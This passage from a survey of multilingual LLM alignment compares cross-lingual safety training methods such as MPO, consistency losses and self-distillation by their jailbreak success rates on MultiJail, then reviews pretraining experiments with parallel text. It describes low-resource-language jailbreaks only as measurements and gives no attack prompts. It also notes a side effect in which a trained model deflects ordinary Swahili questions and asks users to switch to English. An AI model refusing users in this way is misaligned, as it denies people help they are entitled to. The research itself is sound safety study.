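Native speakers also wrote a harder set of test cases. The classifier beat five other moderation systems on these cases in Chinese and Malay, but in Tamil it scored only 41.1, against 62.9 for Google's Model Armor, a general-purpose product. Tan and colleagues plan to look for better Tamil translations to improve its performance.

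## Training methods that use translation pairs as the signal

Plain DPO treats each preference pair as a separate example, so its loss doesn't connect a Swahili request to the English request it was translated from, even when both are in the same batch. Several methods use that connection by starting from a model that behaves well in one language, usually English, and training it to behave the same way when given a translation of the same request.

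### Scoring answers with a translation model

*MAPO* (She, Zou and colleagues, 2024), an early version of this approach, used agreement with English reasoning as the preference signal for mathematics problems. For each problem, the model writes a solution in English and several in a target language such as Swahili. A translation model then scores each Swahili solution Y, without generating a translation, by computing P(Ȳ | Y), the probability that it would translate Y into the English solution Ȳ. A high probability suggests that the two solutions follow the same steps.

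The researchers rank the Swahili solutions by this score. For DPO, every two solutions form a preference pair, so five solutions give ten pairs, and the one with the higher score is the preferred response. PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, uses the score itself as the reward, minus a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

$$
\text{reward}(Y) = P(\bar{Y} \mid Y) - \gamma \log\frac{p(Y)}{q(Y)}
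$$

Here p is the probability under the model in training, q is the probability under the starting model, and γ sets the size of the penalty. The main results come from three rounds of DPO, each using new solutions from the updated model.

The method of She et al. needs problems in every language but no worked solutions. They used about 1,700 arithmetic problems translated into nine languages. On MSVAMP, a test not used in training, the average accuracy of MathOctopus 7B across ten languages rose from 41.2% to 57.4%. Accuracy in Swahili rose from 39.4% to 56.0%, and its gap with English narrowed from 7.0 points to 2.4. Fine-tuning the same model on its own correct solutions raised the average to only 48.7%, so extra practice explains less than half of the gain. Results were much weaker on MGSM, where the average rose from 39.5% to 41.6% and English accuracy fell from 52.0% to 45.6%.

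The score measures agreement with the English solution, whether or not that solution is right. A Swahili solution that repeats an English arithmetic mistake can therefore outrank a correct one. The translation model can also process only a limited length of text, which may make the method unsuitable for longer tasks. The method hasn't helped with refusals. When Zhao and colleagues built safety pairs this way and trained Llama 3.1 8B on them with DPO, the average attack success rate on MultiJail was 16.4%, slightly worse than the 14.7% from DPO on pairs translated by Google.

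### Scoring answers with the model itself

A model trained with DPO in English already contains a usable reward. Rafailov and colleagues showed that the reward for a response depends on how far preference training raised its probability, which a developer can compute by comparing the model's probabilities before and after training. *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses this reward to judge responses in other languages.

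They translated 3,000 English prompts into Spanish, Russian, German and French, and had the model write ten responses to each prompt in its own language. To score a German response, they put it after the English prompt, with an added instruction to answer only in German:

$$
R(y) = \beta \log\frac{p(y \mid x_{en})}{q(y \mid x_{en})} - \alpha\,|y|
$$

In this formula, x_en is the English prompt with the added instruction, |y| is the response length, and α sets the length penalty. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses become a preference pair. The model then trains on these pairs with DPO, plus a term that directly raises the probability of the preferred response. The whole process runs twice.

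Yang and colleagues also tried other scoring methods and checked how often each agreed with GPT-4o about which of two responses was better, using 100 pairs per language. The table gives averages for the four languages other than English. Random guessing would agree 50% of the time.

| How the response is scored | Agreement with GPT-4o |
|---|---|
| After the English prompt | 65% |
| After the prompt in its own language | 56% |
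| Translated into English, after the English prompt | 47% |
| By a separate reward model trained on multilingual preferences | 62% |

Translating the responses made the reward useless, probably because translation removed or distorted the differences between them. The model judged German responses more accurately when it read the request in English, which suggests that part of its difficulty was understanding the request. The lead over the separate reward model is small enough to be due to chance.

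After two rounds, the average win rate against GPT-4 Turbo in five languages rose from 13.7% to 26.4%. Longer responses account for part of this, since the win rate adjusted for length rose only from 12.3% to 18.2%.

In a separate run with lower-resource languages, the win rate rose from 4.4% to 14.1% in Bengali but only from 3.4% to 6.3% in Swahili. English rose from 17.4% to 32.1%, so the absolute gap between English and Swahili nearly doubled, from 13.9 to 25.8 points, while the ratio stayed at about five. A reward can only select among responses the model writes, so if all ten Swahili responses are poor, the best of them is still a poor example. The experiments concern general helpfulness, so they don't show whether refusals would transfer the same way.

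*LaCoMSA* (Tran, O'Sullivan and Nguyen, 2026) gives a response in a lower-resource language a higher reward when the model's internal activations for it are closer to those for its English counterpart. A second factor, computed at the final layer, discourages responses in the wrong language, a common side effect of English-only preference training. With DPO on a model built from Llama 3 8B, the method raised win rates by up to 6.8 points, a relative gain of 55%, which implies a rise from about 12% to 19% in the best case. Because the reward measures similarity to an English answer, it has the same limitation as MAPO's score when that answer is wrong.

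### Matching the English reward gap

MPO, the method that Zhao and colleagues designed for safety, compares languages through the reward gap. For one preference pair, the gap is the average log-probability per token of the safe response minus that of the unsafe one:

$$
RG = \frac{1}{|y_w|}\log p(y_w) - \frac{1}{|y_l|}\log p(y_l)
$$

As in the DPO loss, y_w is the preferred (safe) response and y_l the rejected (unsafe) one, and |y| is the number of tokens. Zhao and colleagues measured the gap for Llama 3.1 8B on 100 safety pairs in six languages, and measured the ASR on the same prompts:

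| Language | Average reward gap | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.58 | 9% |
| Arabic | 0.60 | 15% |
| Chinese | 0.36 | 22% |
| Korean | 0.29 | 50% |
| Swahili | 0.05 | 57% |
| Bengali | 0.04 | 55% |

In English, a typical token of the safe response is nearly five times as probable as a typical token of the unsafe one (e^1.58 is about 4.9), while in Swahili the two are almost equally probable. Dividing by length is essential because harmful answers tend to be longer than refusals. When Zhao and colleagues used DPO's version of the reward, which is summed over the whole response, the gap was larger in Bengali than in English (32.2 against 27.0), even though the model was far less safe in Bengali.

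MPO trains the model until its gap in the target language matches the one it had in English. Its loss has two parts:

$$
\mathcal{L} = \big(\beta\,RG_t - RG_d\big)^2 + \lVert h - h_{ref} \rVert^2
$$

RG_t is the gap on the target-language pair, computed with the model in training. RG_d is the gap on the English version of that pair, computed with a frozen copy of the original model, so it stays constant. The second part preserves the dominant language by penalising any difference between h, the model's activations at the last token of the English text, and h_ref, the same activations in the frozen copy.

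With β set to 1, the value Zhao and colleagues used for Llama, the average gaps give a first-part loss of (0.60 − 1.58)² = 0.96 for Arabic and (0.05 − 1.58)² = 2.34 for Swahili. The size of each update depends on the distance from the target, which is 0.98 for Arabic and 1.53 for Swahili, so the Swahili update is about 1.6 times as large. These averages are only an illustration, because training computes the loss pair by pair. A larger β lowers the target. Zhao and colleagues chose 1.5 for Gemma 2, so the loss reaches zero when the target language has two-thirds of the English gap.

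DPO's loss keeps falling as the margin between the responses grows, whereas MPO's loss rises again once the gap passes the target. If a model prefers the safe response more strongly in Arabic than in English, MPO will weaken that preference. Zhao and colleagues write that the model would keep or widen its gap, but the gradient they derive would narrow it.

#### Results on MultiJail

The training data was the same 700 pairs used for DPO. The preferred responses were the model's own English refusals and their translations. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) on MultiJail for Llama 3.1 8B.

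| Language | Before training | After DPO | After MPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 14.60% | 6.35% | 2.22% |
| Chinese | 20.32% | 3.17% | 0.95% |
| Arabic | 16.83% | 2.54% | 1.90% |
| Korean | 52.38% | 15.87% | 4.76% |
| Bengali | 49.52% | 22.86% | 12.38% |
| Swahili | 37.78% | 37.14% | 10.79% |

DPO made responses in Chinese much safer but barely changed those in Swahili, so the gap between the English and Swahili failure rates widened from 23.2 percentage points to 30.8. MPO narrowed the gap to 8.6 points and reduced Swahili failures from 119 to 34 out of 315 prompts. The ratio of Swahili to English failures still rose from 2.6 before training to 4.9, but the higher ratio is based on only seven English failures.

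MPO had little effect on general ability. Llama's average score on a conversation test in seven languages rose from 5.17 to 5.25 out of 10 after MPO, and to 5.35 after DPO.

The benefit was smaller for the other models. Gemma 2 9B was safer to begin with, and its average attack success rate fell from 11.0% to 6.8%. For Qwen2.5 7B, the Swahili rate fell only from 98.1% to 92.4%. Qwen2.5 often writes irrelevant answers in Swahili, and this test counts those as successful attacks. A model that can't write a meaningful refusal in a language therefore can't score well in that language, even if it strongly prefers the safe response.

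Other researchers have had mixed results with MPO. In *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*, Llama 3 8B had an average ASR of 11.8% on MultiJail after MPO and 8.4% after DPO. MPO was much safer than DPO in Swahili (14.9% against 53.3%) but much less safe in Bengali (22.2% against 1.6%), although the training data included Bengali. GPT-4o wrote the responses in that experiment, whereas Zhao and colleagues used the model's own refusals, so MPO may depend on refusals that the model is already likely to produce.

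#### How much the English pairing contributes

Zhao and colleagues tested whether the target has to come from English. In some runs they replaced the English gap with the gap from another language, and in others with a fixed number for every pair. The table lists the results by target size. Before training, Llama's average attack success rate (ASR) on MultiJail was 31.9%.

| Source of the target | Average target | Average ASR |
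|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 0.04 | 58.2% |
| Swahili | 0.05 | 44.5% |
| Fixed number | 0.10 | 56.9% |
| Fixed number | 0.50 | 21.2% |
| Arabic | 0.60 | 17.0% |
| Fixed number | 1.00 | 7.2% |
| English | 1.58 | 6.0% |
| Fixed number | 1.58 | 5.1% |
| Fixed number | 2.00 | 2.1% |

The size of the target predicts most of the result. Very small targets made the model less safe than before training, which is expected from a loss that penalises large gaps. Arabic, Bengali and Swahili probably did badly as teachers because their gaps were small.

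A fixed target of 1.58, the average of the English gaps, worked about as well as the gaps themselves. Zhao and colleagues describe its gains as limited and conclude that a separate target for each pair is better, but the differences in their results are small. The fixed target had a slightly lower ASR than MPO and a slightly lower conversation score (5.17 against 5.25). The English gaps may therefore contribute little more than a reasonable value for the target. That value matters, since a fixed target of 2.0 made the model even safer but cut its conversation score to 4.47.

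Other changes did more damage. When Zhao and colleagues stopped dividing by length, the average ASR rose to 45.1%. It rose to 42.1% when they replaced the term that preserves English activations with a common penalty on changes in the output probabilities. Removing the term altogether lowered the ASR slightly, to 4.9%, but also lowered the conversation score to 4.86. Computing the English gap with the model in training instead of the frozen copy gave an average ASR of about 65%, perhaps because the model can then reduce the loss by shrinking both gaps to zero.

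#### Noisy translations and more data

Zhao and colleagues designed MPO to cope with poor translations, but its loss offers no obvious protection against a translation that swaps the meanings of the two responses. Correctly translated pairs stop affecting training once they reach the target gap of 1.58. A swapped pair with a gap of −1.58 is still 3.16 away from the target, so it continues to push the model strongly in the wrong direction.

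In the researchers' experiments, MPO nevertheless handled noise better than the alternatives. They translated the training data with three versions of the translation model NLLB, with 0.6, 1.3 and 3.3 billion parameters. MPO had the lowest ASR with all three, while results for the other methods varied considerably. The errors in these translations may have been awkward wording more often than reversed meanings. MPO also did well on pairs from other sources, with an average ASR of 4.7% on pairs chosen with MAPO's translation score, compared with 16.4% for DPO. On pairs that the model had translated itself, MPO averaged 5.6% and a version of DPO averaged 34.5%.

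All the methods improved more slowly as the number of pairs per language increased, and some of the alternatives to MPO eventually got worse.

### Making translated prompts look alike inside the model

MPO still needs both responses in every target language. *Align Once, Benefit Multilingually* (Bu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) translates only the prompts, keeps the preference pairs in English, and adds a Multi-Lingual Consistency loss that directly trains for representation alignment.

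At each training step, the model processes the same prompt in ten languages. For each version, the method takes the final-layer activations at the prompt's last token, applies a learned linear map, and scales the result to length one. If the model represented all ten versions identically, the ten resulting vectors would point in the same direction.

The loss checks this with singular values, which measure how strongly a set of vectors is concentrated along each of several perpendicular directions. Ten identical vectors of length one have a largest singular value of √10, or 3.16, and the rest are zero. Ten perpendicular vectors have ten equal values. For m languages, with the values in order from σ₁, the largest, the loss for one prompt is

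$$
\mathcal{L}_{cons} = -\log \frac{e^{\sigma_1/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{m} e^{\sigma_j/\tau}}
$$

The constant τ controls how sharply the loss distinguishes large values from small ones.

For example, with two languages whose vectors have cosine similarity c, the singular values are √(1 + c) and √(1 − c). Unrelated vectors (c = 0) give two equal values and a loss of 0.693. With τ = 0.2, a similarity of 0.2 gives a loss of 0.31, and identical vectors give 0.001. The loss is just as low for vectors that point in opposite directions, but Bu and colleagues found that the average similarities between languages were positive before training.

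Training minimises the English DPO loss plus the consistency loss weighted by λ. DPO teaches the model to refuse in English, and the consistency loss makes the model's internal representation of the Swahili prompt resemble that of the English one, so the model should also refuse in Swahili. Neuron-targeted training, by contrast, updates only selected parts of the model.

Bu and colleagues used 2,835 English preference pairs and had GPT-4o translate the prompts into nine languages. The full training set had about 1.8 million tokens, compared with about 15 million for MPO. The table shows the share of Qwen2.5 7B's answers to 180 held-out prompts that were safe.

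| Language | Before training | English DPO | MPO | English DPO with consistency loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 93.3% | 99.4% | 81.1% | 99.4% |
| Arabic | 93.9% | 96.1% | 78.3% | 98.3% |
| Bengali | 53.3% | 70.6% | 77.2% | 95.0% |
| Urdu | 33.9% | 50.6% | 70.6% | 92.8% |
| Pashto | 21.1% | 30.0% | 59.4% | 91.1% |
| Kurdish | 12.2% | 17.2% | 42.8% | 97.2% |
| Swahili | 6.1% | 7.2% | 4.4% | 92.8% |

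The comparison with English DPO is fair because both versions learned from the same responses. The consistency loss raised the share of safe answers in Swahili by more than 85 percentage points. It also worked in languages outside the training data: across Korean, Italian, Javanese, Thai and Vietnamese, the average attack success rate on MultiJail was 0.5%, compared with 3.6% for English DPO. The comparison with MPO is less fair because Bu and colleagues trained it on translated responses from a different model.

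The Swahili results also depend heavily on which answers count as successful attacks. Before training, Qwen2.5's ASR on the Swahili part of MultiJail was 98.1% in Zhao and colleagues' test but 30.8% in Bu and colleagues', probably because Bu and colleagues counted only harmful answers as successful attacks. The same rule would explain why MPO had a Swahili ASR of 0.3% in Bu and colleagues' MultiJail test but gave safe answers to only 4.4% of the prompts in the table. Most of its answers were probably neither harmful nor meaningful.

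#### Safe answers in the wrong language

A serious side effect of the consistency loss is that the model often answers prompts in low-resource languages in English. In one example, the model was asked in Swahili which country to bomb. Before training, it named Kenya and added garbled text about maize. Afterwards, it replied in English that the question seemed to be in Swahili and asked the user to rephrase it in English or another language. That reply is harmless, but someone with an ordinary question in Swahili might get the same one. Bu and colleagues didn't measure language consistency or over-refusal, so the table may overstate how useful the safer model is.

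Qwen2.5's general knowledge score in 14 languages other than English fell from 55.2% to 52.7%, while Gemma 2's rose from 49.3% to 54.6%. Applying the loss at middle to late layers improved Qwen2.5's multilingual knowledge, but applying it at the final layer gave the best safety.

Poor translations caused a similar problem. When Bu and colleagues corrupted 30% of the translated sentences, the average share of safe answers stayed at about 96%, but Qwen2.5's knowledge score fell further, to 45.8%. A developer who checked only refusals would miss this drop. Refusing a harmful request may require only a rough idea of what it means, while answering a knowledge question takes a more exact understanding, which training on faulty translations could damage.

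Aligning a model's representations of different languages doesn't always make it safer. Zhao and colleagues tested two earlier methods that do this. CLA left Llama 3.1's average attack success rate on MultiJail almost unchanged, at 30.2%, while LENS raised it to 49.8%.

### Learning from the model's own answers

*Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* removes the need for response data, even in English. In distillation, a student model learns to imitate a teacher. Here both are the same model with different prompts. The student receives only a request in the target language, such as Bengali. The teacher receives the Bengali request, the English version, and an instruction to reason in English before answering in Bengali. This makes the teacher more likely to identify a harmful request and refuse it.

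In the on-policy version, the student writes an answer. At each token, the method compares the probabilities that the student and the teacher give to every possible next token, and trains the student to match the teacher. In the off-policy version, the teacher writes the answer instead. In both, the teacher's parameters stay frozen. The loss for an answer of T tokens is

$$
\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t \sum_{v} p_S(v)\log\frac{p_S(v)}{p_T(v)}
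$$

where p_S(v) and p_T(v) are the probabilities that the student and teacher give to token v at position t. The inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two agree completely.

The weight w_t concentrates training on the tokens that decide whether the answer is a refusal. It is the teacher's confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, multiplied by one minus the student's probability for the teacher's most likely token. If that token is "cannot", the teacher's confidence is 0.95 and the student gives the word a probability of 10%, the weight is 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.86. If the student already gives it a probability of 98%, the weight is only 0.02. The method then rescales the weights so that they average one over the answer. The weights help, but most of the benefit comes from the teacher. On Llama 3 8B, the on-policy version's average ASR on MultiJail was 3.3% without the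 weights and 2.0% with them.

Training used harmful requests from XSafety in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali, and testing covered ten languages. Llama 3's attack success rate fell from 69.5% to 4.1% in Swahili and from 39.4% to 5.1% in Javanese, although neither language was in the training data.

Qwen3 8B improved much less in Swahili, where its combined rate of harmful and invalid answers fell from 94.9% to 63.8% in the off-policy version. Harmful answers made up only 6.7 points of the 63.8%. The other 57.1 points were invalid answers, such as text that didn't form a natural sentence. The model reasoned safely in English but couldn't turn its conclusion into a usable Swahili answer. More safety training would do little for this model in Swahili until it writes the language better.

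The teacher needs both kinds of information in its prompt. The table shows on-policy results for Llama 3 as the information in that prompt varies. The results include average accuracy on MMMLU, a test of general knowledge in 15 languages.

| What the teacher sees besides the request | Average ASR on MultiJail | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 21.2% | 48.2% |
| English version of the request | 7.0% | 30.3% |
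| Instruction to reason in English | 8.0% | 34.6% |
| Both | 2.0% | 48.2% |
| A written refusal | 11.6% | 18.6% |

Showing the teacher a ready-made refusal damaged general knowledge the most. The researchers suggest that the student then learns a shortcut instead of the judgement behind the refusal. Keeping the teacher frozen also mattered, because when they let it gradually follow the student, Qwen3's average ASR rose as high as 35.5%, worse than before training.

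The researchers put the cost of response data at zero, compared with $1,200 for preference pairs written by GPT-4o. This excludes the cost of the requests, which professional translators had already checked for XSafety. A developer starting with a new language would have to pay for that work or accept errors in the teacher's prompt. The method also assumes that the model is already safe in English and can follow the instruction. Human annotators agreed with the automated judge on more than 97% of a sample of answers, but they read English machine translations, which could make a poorly written Swahili answer look better than it was.

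### Whether English is the best teacher

These methods usually treat English as the standard to copy, but the evidence is divided on whether this is best for models with strong Chinese. When Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 with MPO, the average attack success rate on MultiJail was 30.3% with Chinese as the dominant language and 35.6% with English. For Bengali, the rates were 53.7% and 64.4%. Using English also made the model less safe in Chinese than before training, raising the attack success rate from 10.2% to 13.7%.

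Self-distillation gave the opposite result on the newer Qwen3. In the on-policy version, average ASR was 10.0% with English teaching and 11.8% with Chinese. English was also slightly better in the off-policy version. The two experiments used different models and methods, and either difference could explain the reversal.

English is a riskier choice of dominant language in MPO for models that are safer in other languages. Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B both had their highest attack success rates in English on some tests. If their reward gaps rank the languages in the same order of safety, MPO with English as the dominant language would make these models less safe in the other languages, bringing them closer to the English level.

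One answer to this problem is routing, which means choosing the teaching language separately for each request or target language. This requires predicting which language will work best. Choosing by reward gap would have favoured English for Qwen2.5 (1.87 against 1.81 for Chinese), but English turned out to be the worse teaching language. Choosing by ASR on the same 100 prompts would have favoured Chinese (9% against 13% for English), but a difference of four prompts is weak evidence.

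Routing could be most useful for local harms. A model might detect a regional insult in Malay but not in English, in which case its response to the Malay version of the request should be the training signal for the English version.

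## Experiments that add or remove parallel text in general training

Many developers, including the Apertus team, mix parallel text into pretraining, often because they believe it teaches a model to represent a sentence and its translation in the same way, so that later training in English carries over more easily to other languages. Researchers test this by training models that differ only in the amount or arrangement of parallel text in their training data.

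The effect of parallel text depends on the ability being tested. Models trained without it translate much worse, but they match whole sentences across languages about as well as models trained with it. Their scores on tests of understanding in a single language hardly change. Mathematical reasoning improves somewhat when a model is trained on the same problems in two languages. Most of these models have only 1 to 2 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the much larger models in everyday use.

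### Shared representations without parallel text

*On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations* (Leino and Tiedemann, 2026) compares four English–Finnish models, each with 1.4 billion parameters and trained on 200 billion tokens. Parallel data made up 0%, 1%, 2% or 5% of the tokens, and every model was trained on four times as much English as Finnish. To keep subject matter and style constant, the researchers drew 5% of each model's text from the same translation dataset, so the main difference between the models was how often a sentence appeared next to its translation.

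Cosine similarity, which measures how closely two sets of activations point in the same direction, was unreliable. Unrelated sentences also scored high, and even in an untrained model, translations scored higher than random pairs, perhaps because many names are spelled the same in both languages.

A better measure was projection-weighted canonical correlation analysis (PWCCA). It compares a model's activations for 20,000 English sentences with its activations for their Finnish translations, and finds pairs of patterns, one in the English activations and one in the Finnish, that rise and fall together. For example, both patterns in a pair might be strong whenever a sentence is about sport. PWCCA then averages the pairs' correlations, giving more weight to patterns that account for more of the activations. A score of 1 means the patterns match perfectly. The score can be high even if the model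 stores the same information in different places for the two languages.

All four models' scores peaked near 0.7 in their middle layers, well above those for an untrained model or for shuffled sentence pairs. The amount of parallel data made no clear difference.

Leino and Tiedemann did find two small effects. One was that the model without parallel data had more neurons that responded strongly to Finnish in particular (496, compared with 398 to 437 in the other three models). However, the number of these neurons did not fall steadily as parallel data increased, and it grew during training in all four models, so it may be a poor measure of sharing between languages.

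The other effect appeared early in training. The researchers made each model continue English stories in Finnish by adding a fixed "Finnish" direction to its activations. They compared how well these continuations fitted the story with how well the model continued a Finnish translation of it. During the first 20,000 of about 95,000 training steps, the gap between the two was smallest for the model with 5% parallel data and largest for the one with none. By the end, the gap was almost the same for both models, at 0.57 and 0.58 points on a scale from 1 to 4.

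The experiment covers one language pair, one model size and at most 5% parallel data. Ordinary web pages may also contain translations that the researchers did not know about. If a small amount of parallel text is enough to align the two languages, the 0% model may have been trained on enough of it.

### Removing bilingual pages

A second experiment helps with the problem of hidden translations. In *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*, Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained 1.35-billion-parameter models on English web text combined with French, German or Spanish. For each language pair, they trained one model on all the text and another on the same text with the bilingual documents removed.

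Bilingual documents made up about 2% of the text. Only 14% of them were parallel, such as theses with abstracts in two languages, so parallel documents made up about 0.3% of the text. Another 72% of the bilingual documents mixed languages without translating, for instance by quoting a foreign song. The rest combined unrelated text, such as an English article with a French notice about software.

The researchers then tested how well each model matched translations. For each of 3,000 sentences, they checked whether the sentence in the other language with the most similar activations was its translation. They did the same for 2,000 word pairs. The table shows how often the match was correct at three of the 24 layers, numbered from 0.

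| Layer | Sentences: all text | Sentences: bilingual pages removed | Words: all text | Words: bilingual pages removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 60.6% | 55.9% | 40.7% | 19.7% |
| 12 | 93.7% | 92.5% | 68.7% | 55.1% |
| 23 | 81.2% | 79.4% | 25.5% | 18.4% |

Sentence matching declined only slightly, which supports Leino and Tiedemann's result, although the filter may have missed some short translated passages. Word matching declined much more. A sentence contains several clues to its meaning, so a model can match it to its translation even when it can't match every word. PWCCA also compared whole sentences, so it could have missed a decline in word matching.

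Researchers only partly understand how models learn to match languages without deliberate translations. Körner, Matveev and colleagues (2026), in *Copy First, Translate Later*, followed a 1.7-billion-parameter model as it learned nine languages. When asked to translate a word, the model at first mostly copied words from the prompt, which works for words that two languages share. After about 11 billion tokens, it began to translate words that share no tokens with their translations, and it eventually translated 32.1% of all the test words correctly. Some incidental parallel text remained in the training data. Leino and Tiedemann suggest another possible cause, that a model with limited capacity saves space by using the same features for both languages.

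### Translation depends on parallel text

Losing word matches made translation much worse. Shao and colleagues measured translation quality with BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how much its wording overlaps with a human translation. Removing the bilingual documents lowered the average score from 22.3 to 9.8. Restoring only the parallel documents raised it to 20.2, while restoring only the documents that mixed languages raised it to 12.4.

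In a sample of English-to-German translations, only 43.6% of the outputs from the models trained without bilingual documents were in German, compared with 86.6% for the model trained on all the text. The outputs that were in German scored only 7.7 BLEU, against 17.4. These translations usually kept the main idea but lost details. In one example, "kids" became "Familie", the German word for family.

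The position of the translations matters as well. In *Just Go Parallel*, Qorib, Li and Ng (2025) trained 1.1-billion-parameter models mostly on English, with 4.5 billion tokens of Indonesian and Chinese sentences and their English translations. One model was trained on each sentence next to its translation, and another on the same sentences with the English ones shuffled. The first scored 21.95 BLEU when translating from English to Indonesian, and the second scored 1.98. Adding five example translations to the test prompt raised the second model's score only to 3.31, so failure to recognise the task doesn't fully explain its poor performance.

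This experiment and Leino and Tiedemann's both changed how translations were paired while keeping the source of the text much the same. Pairing greatly improved translation in one and barely affected sentence similarity in the other. These results are compatible, because a model can represent two sentences similarly without being able to translate one into the other.

Parallel text improved translation most when it came at the end of training. The English–Indonesian score was 35.91 when Qorib and colleagues put all the parallel text last and 7.42 when they put it first, because the model later forgot much of what it had learned. With the parallel text last, the average score on English common-sense tests was 49.1%, slightly lower than the 50.4% with no parallel text.

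### Understanding in a single language

Shao and colleagues also tested their models on understanding and reasoning in one language at a time. Removing bilingual documents changed the average score from 35.5% to 35.2% in German, from 41.5% to 42.0% in Spanish and from 41.7% to 41.5% in French.

Some of these tests could hardly have detected a loss. On a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing, the models scored between 48% and 53% in the three languages, about what guessing would give. HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a text, is better evidence because the German scores were above the 25% that guessing would give. They were 34.8% before removal and 35.0% after.

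Removing bilingual documents had mixed effects on questions that involved two languages. The score fell from 30.4% to 27.5% when the model had to read a passage in one language and answer in another, but rose from 21.7% to 23.2% when only the question was in a different language.

#### Joining documents to their translations

In *How to Use Parallel Data for Multilingual Pretraining*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested pairing on a much larger scale. They trained 1.3-billion-parameter models on English web documents and their machine translations into French or Swahili. For some models they joined each document to its translation, and for others they kept the two separate.

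Joining documents with their translations did not consistently improve understanding. Over 200 billion tokens of training, the two arrangements' average scores never differed by more than 1.64 points, and each was ahead at times. The researchers think a model trained on joined documents learns to rely on the translation beside the text, which is missing when someone asks a question in one language. In English and French, these models made better use of a translation when they had one, but were worse at predicting text without it.

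The researchers therefore tried joining the documents for the first 100 billion tokens and separating them for the next 20 billion. They also tried the reverse order. The table shows the English–Swahili results after 120 billion tokens, with BLEU scores averaged over both translation directions.

| Arrangement of documents | English | Swahili | Gap | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate throughout | 53.08% | 45.69% | 7.39 points | 9.07 |
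| Joined throughout | 51.12% | 45.02% | 6.10 points | 12.28 |
| Joined, then separate | 52.51% | 47.72% | 4.79 points | 13.18 |
| Separate, then joined | 54.24% | 45.98% | 8.26 points | 1.54 |

Joining first and separating later raised the Swahili score by two points and narrowed the gap with English from 7.4 to 4.8 points. The gap narrowed partly because the English score fell. The narrowing also depends on few answers. Four extra mistakes on a 100-question English test account for one of the 2.6 points, and 27 more correct answers on two Swahili tests account for another 1.5.

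The researchers also gradually lowered the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, during the last 20 billion tokens for the models that switched arrangement, but kept it constant for the others. Lowering the learning rate near the end usually improves a model by itself, and both orders of switching reached the same bilingual average of 50.11%. A model trained on separate documents throughout, with the same reduction in learning rate, would show how much of the gain came from joining the documents.

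In English and French, joining first and separating later also beat keeping the documents separate in all three of Huang and colleagues' comparisons, but by only 0.91, 0.05 and 0.40 points. Translation improved much more, with an average BLEU score of 34.03 after 120 billion tokens, compared with 19.25 for separate documents.

#### How much parallel text to add

Han, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MUBENCH*, varied the amount of parallel text used to train six English–Chinese models, each with 1.2 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens of training data. Half the models were trained on equal amounts of the two languages, and half on nine times as much English as Chinese. Within each group, parallel text replaced 0, 10 or 40 billion tokens of ordinary text.

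Ten billion tokens of parallel text improved results on tests of understanding and factual knowledge, mainly in Chinese. The effect was strongest in the models trained mostly on English, whose Chinese performance matched that of a model trained on 250 billion Chinese tokens. Forty billion tokens added little more and lowered some scores, including on Winogrande, the common-sense test. A translation repeats the content of the original document, so a large amount of parallel text leaves less room for new information.

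This comparison can't separate the effect of pairing from the effect of content. The researchers translated English text into Chinese and kept only the good translations, so the Chinese half may have helped because it contained useful material. Adding the same Chinese translations without the English originals beside them would test this.

The benefit may be greater in languages with less text. Ji, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Massively Multilingual Adaptation of Large Language Models Using Bilingual Translation Data*, continued the pretraining of Llama 3 models in 500 languages, with and without bilingual translation data. The translations tended to improve performance, especially in low-resource languages. However, *Rethinking Multilingual Continual Pretraining* (2025) cites work by Kale and colleagues (2021) in which the benefits shrank as models grew.

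### Practising the same mathematics problems in two languages

Parallel data can also help after pretraining. In *How Well Does Mathematical Reasoning Transfer Across Languages in English-Centric LLMs?*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5 7B on 1,000 English mathematics problems. Most of the reward was for correct final answers, and some was for a clear format and for replying in the language of the question. They then added translations of the same problems. The table shows average accuracy on a separate mathematics test in 11 languages.

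| Training problems | Total | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1,000 | 54.24% |
| English | 2,000 | 55.82% |
| English and the same problems in Russian | 2,000 | 57.87% |
| English | 3,000 | 57.13% |
| English and the same problems in Russian and French | 3,000 | 58.38% |

Adding the Russian versions narrowed the gap between English and the average of the other ten languages from 27.46 to 22.58 points. Doubling the number of English problems accounts for less than half of the rise in average accuracy, so the second language itself also helped. Adding more languages helped less. With seven added languages, the average reached 59.5%, but English accuracy fell from 79.2% to 76.6%.

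Yang and colleagues tested whether it mattered that the problems were the same by replacing the Russian translations with 1,000 different Russian problems of similar type and difficulty. Across 44 combinations of language and test, the translated problems gave higher accuracy in 28, lower in 8 and equal in 8. Their average advantage was one percentage point. It was 1.6 points in low-resource languages that were not in the training data, and close to zero in Russian.

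Another check suggests that much of the benefit comes from being able to write out the reasoning in the user's language. In the main test, the researchers told each model to answer in the language of the question. When they removed that instruction, the English-only model replied in the wrong language 75.8% of the time, but its accuracy rose to 57.8%, close to the 58.4% of the model trained in English and Russian. The bilingual model still replied in the right language more than 99% of the time. Replying in the right language is a considerable improvement for someone who reads only Thai, even if the model's underlying mathematical ability has changed little.

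### Facts can stay in one language

Similar sentence representations do not guarantee that a model can use a fact in every language it knows. Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, invented 2,048 facts, such as the products of made-up companies, and controlled how often each appeared in each language during pretraining. They then fitted the equation

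$$
\text{accuracy}_A = \alpha + \beta_A N_A + \beta_B N_B
$$

where N_A and N_B are the number of times a fact appeared in languages A and B, and the accuracy is for questions in language A. Their transfer score is 100 × β_B/β_A, averaged over both directions. It would be 100% if reading a fact in one language helped as much as reading it in the other.

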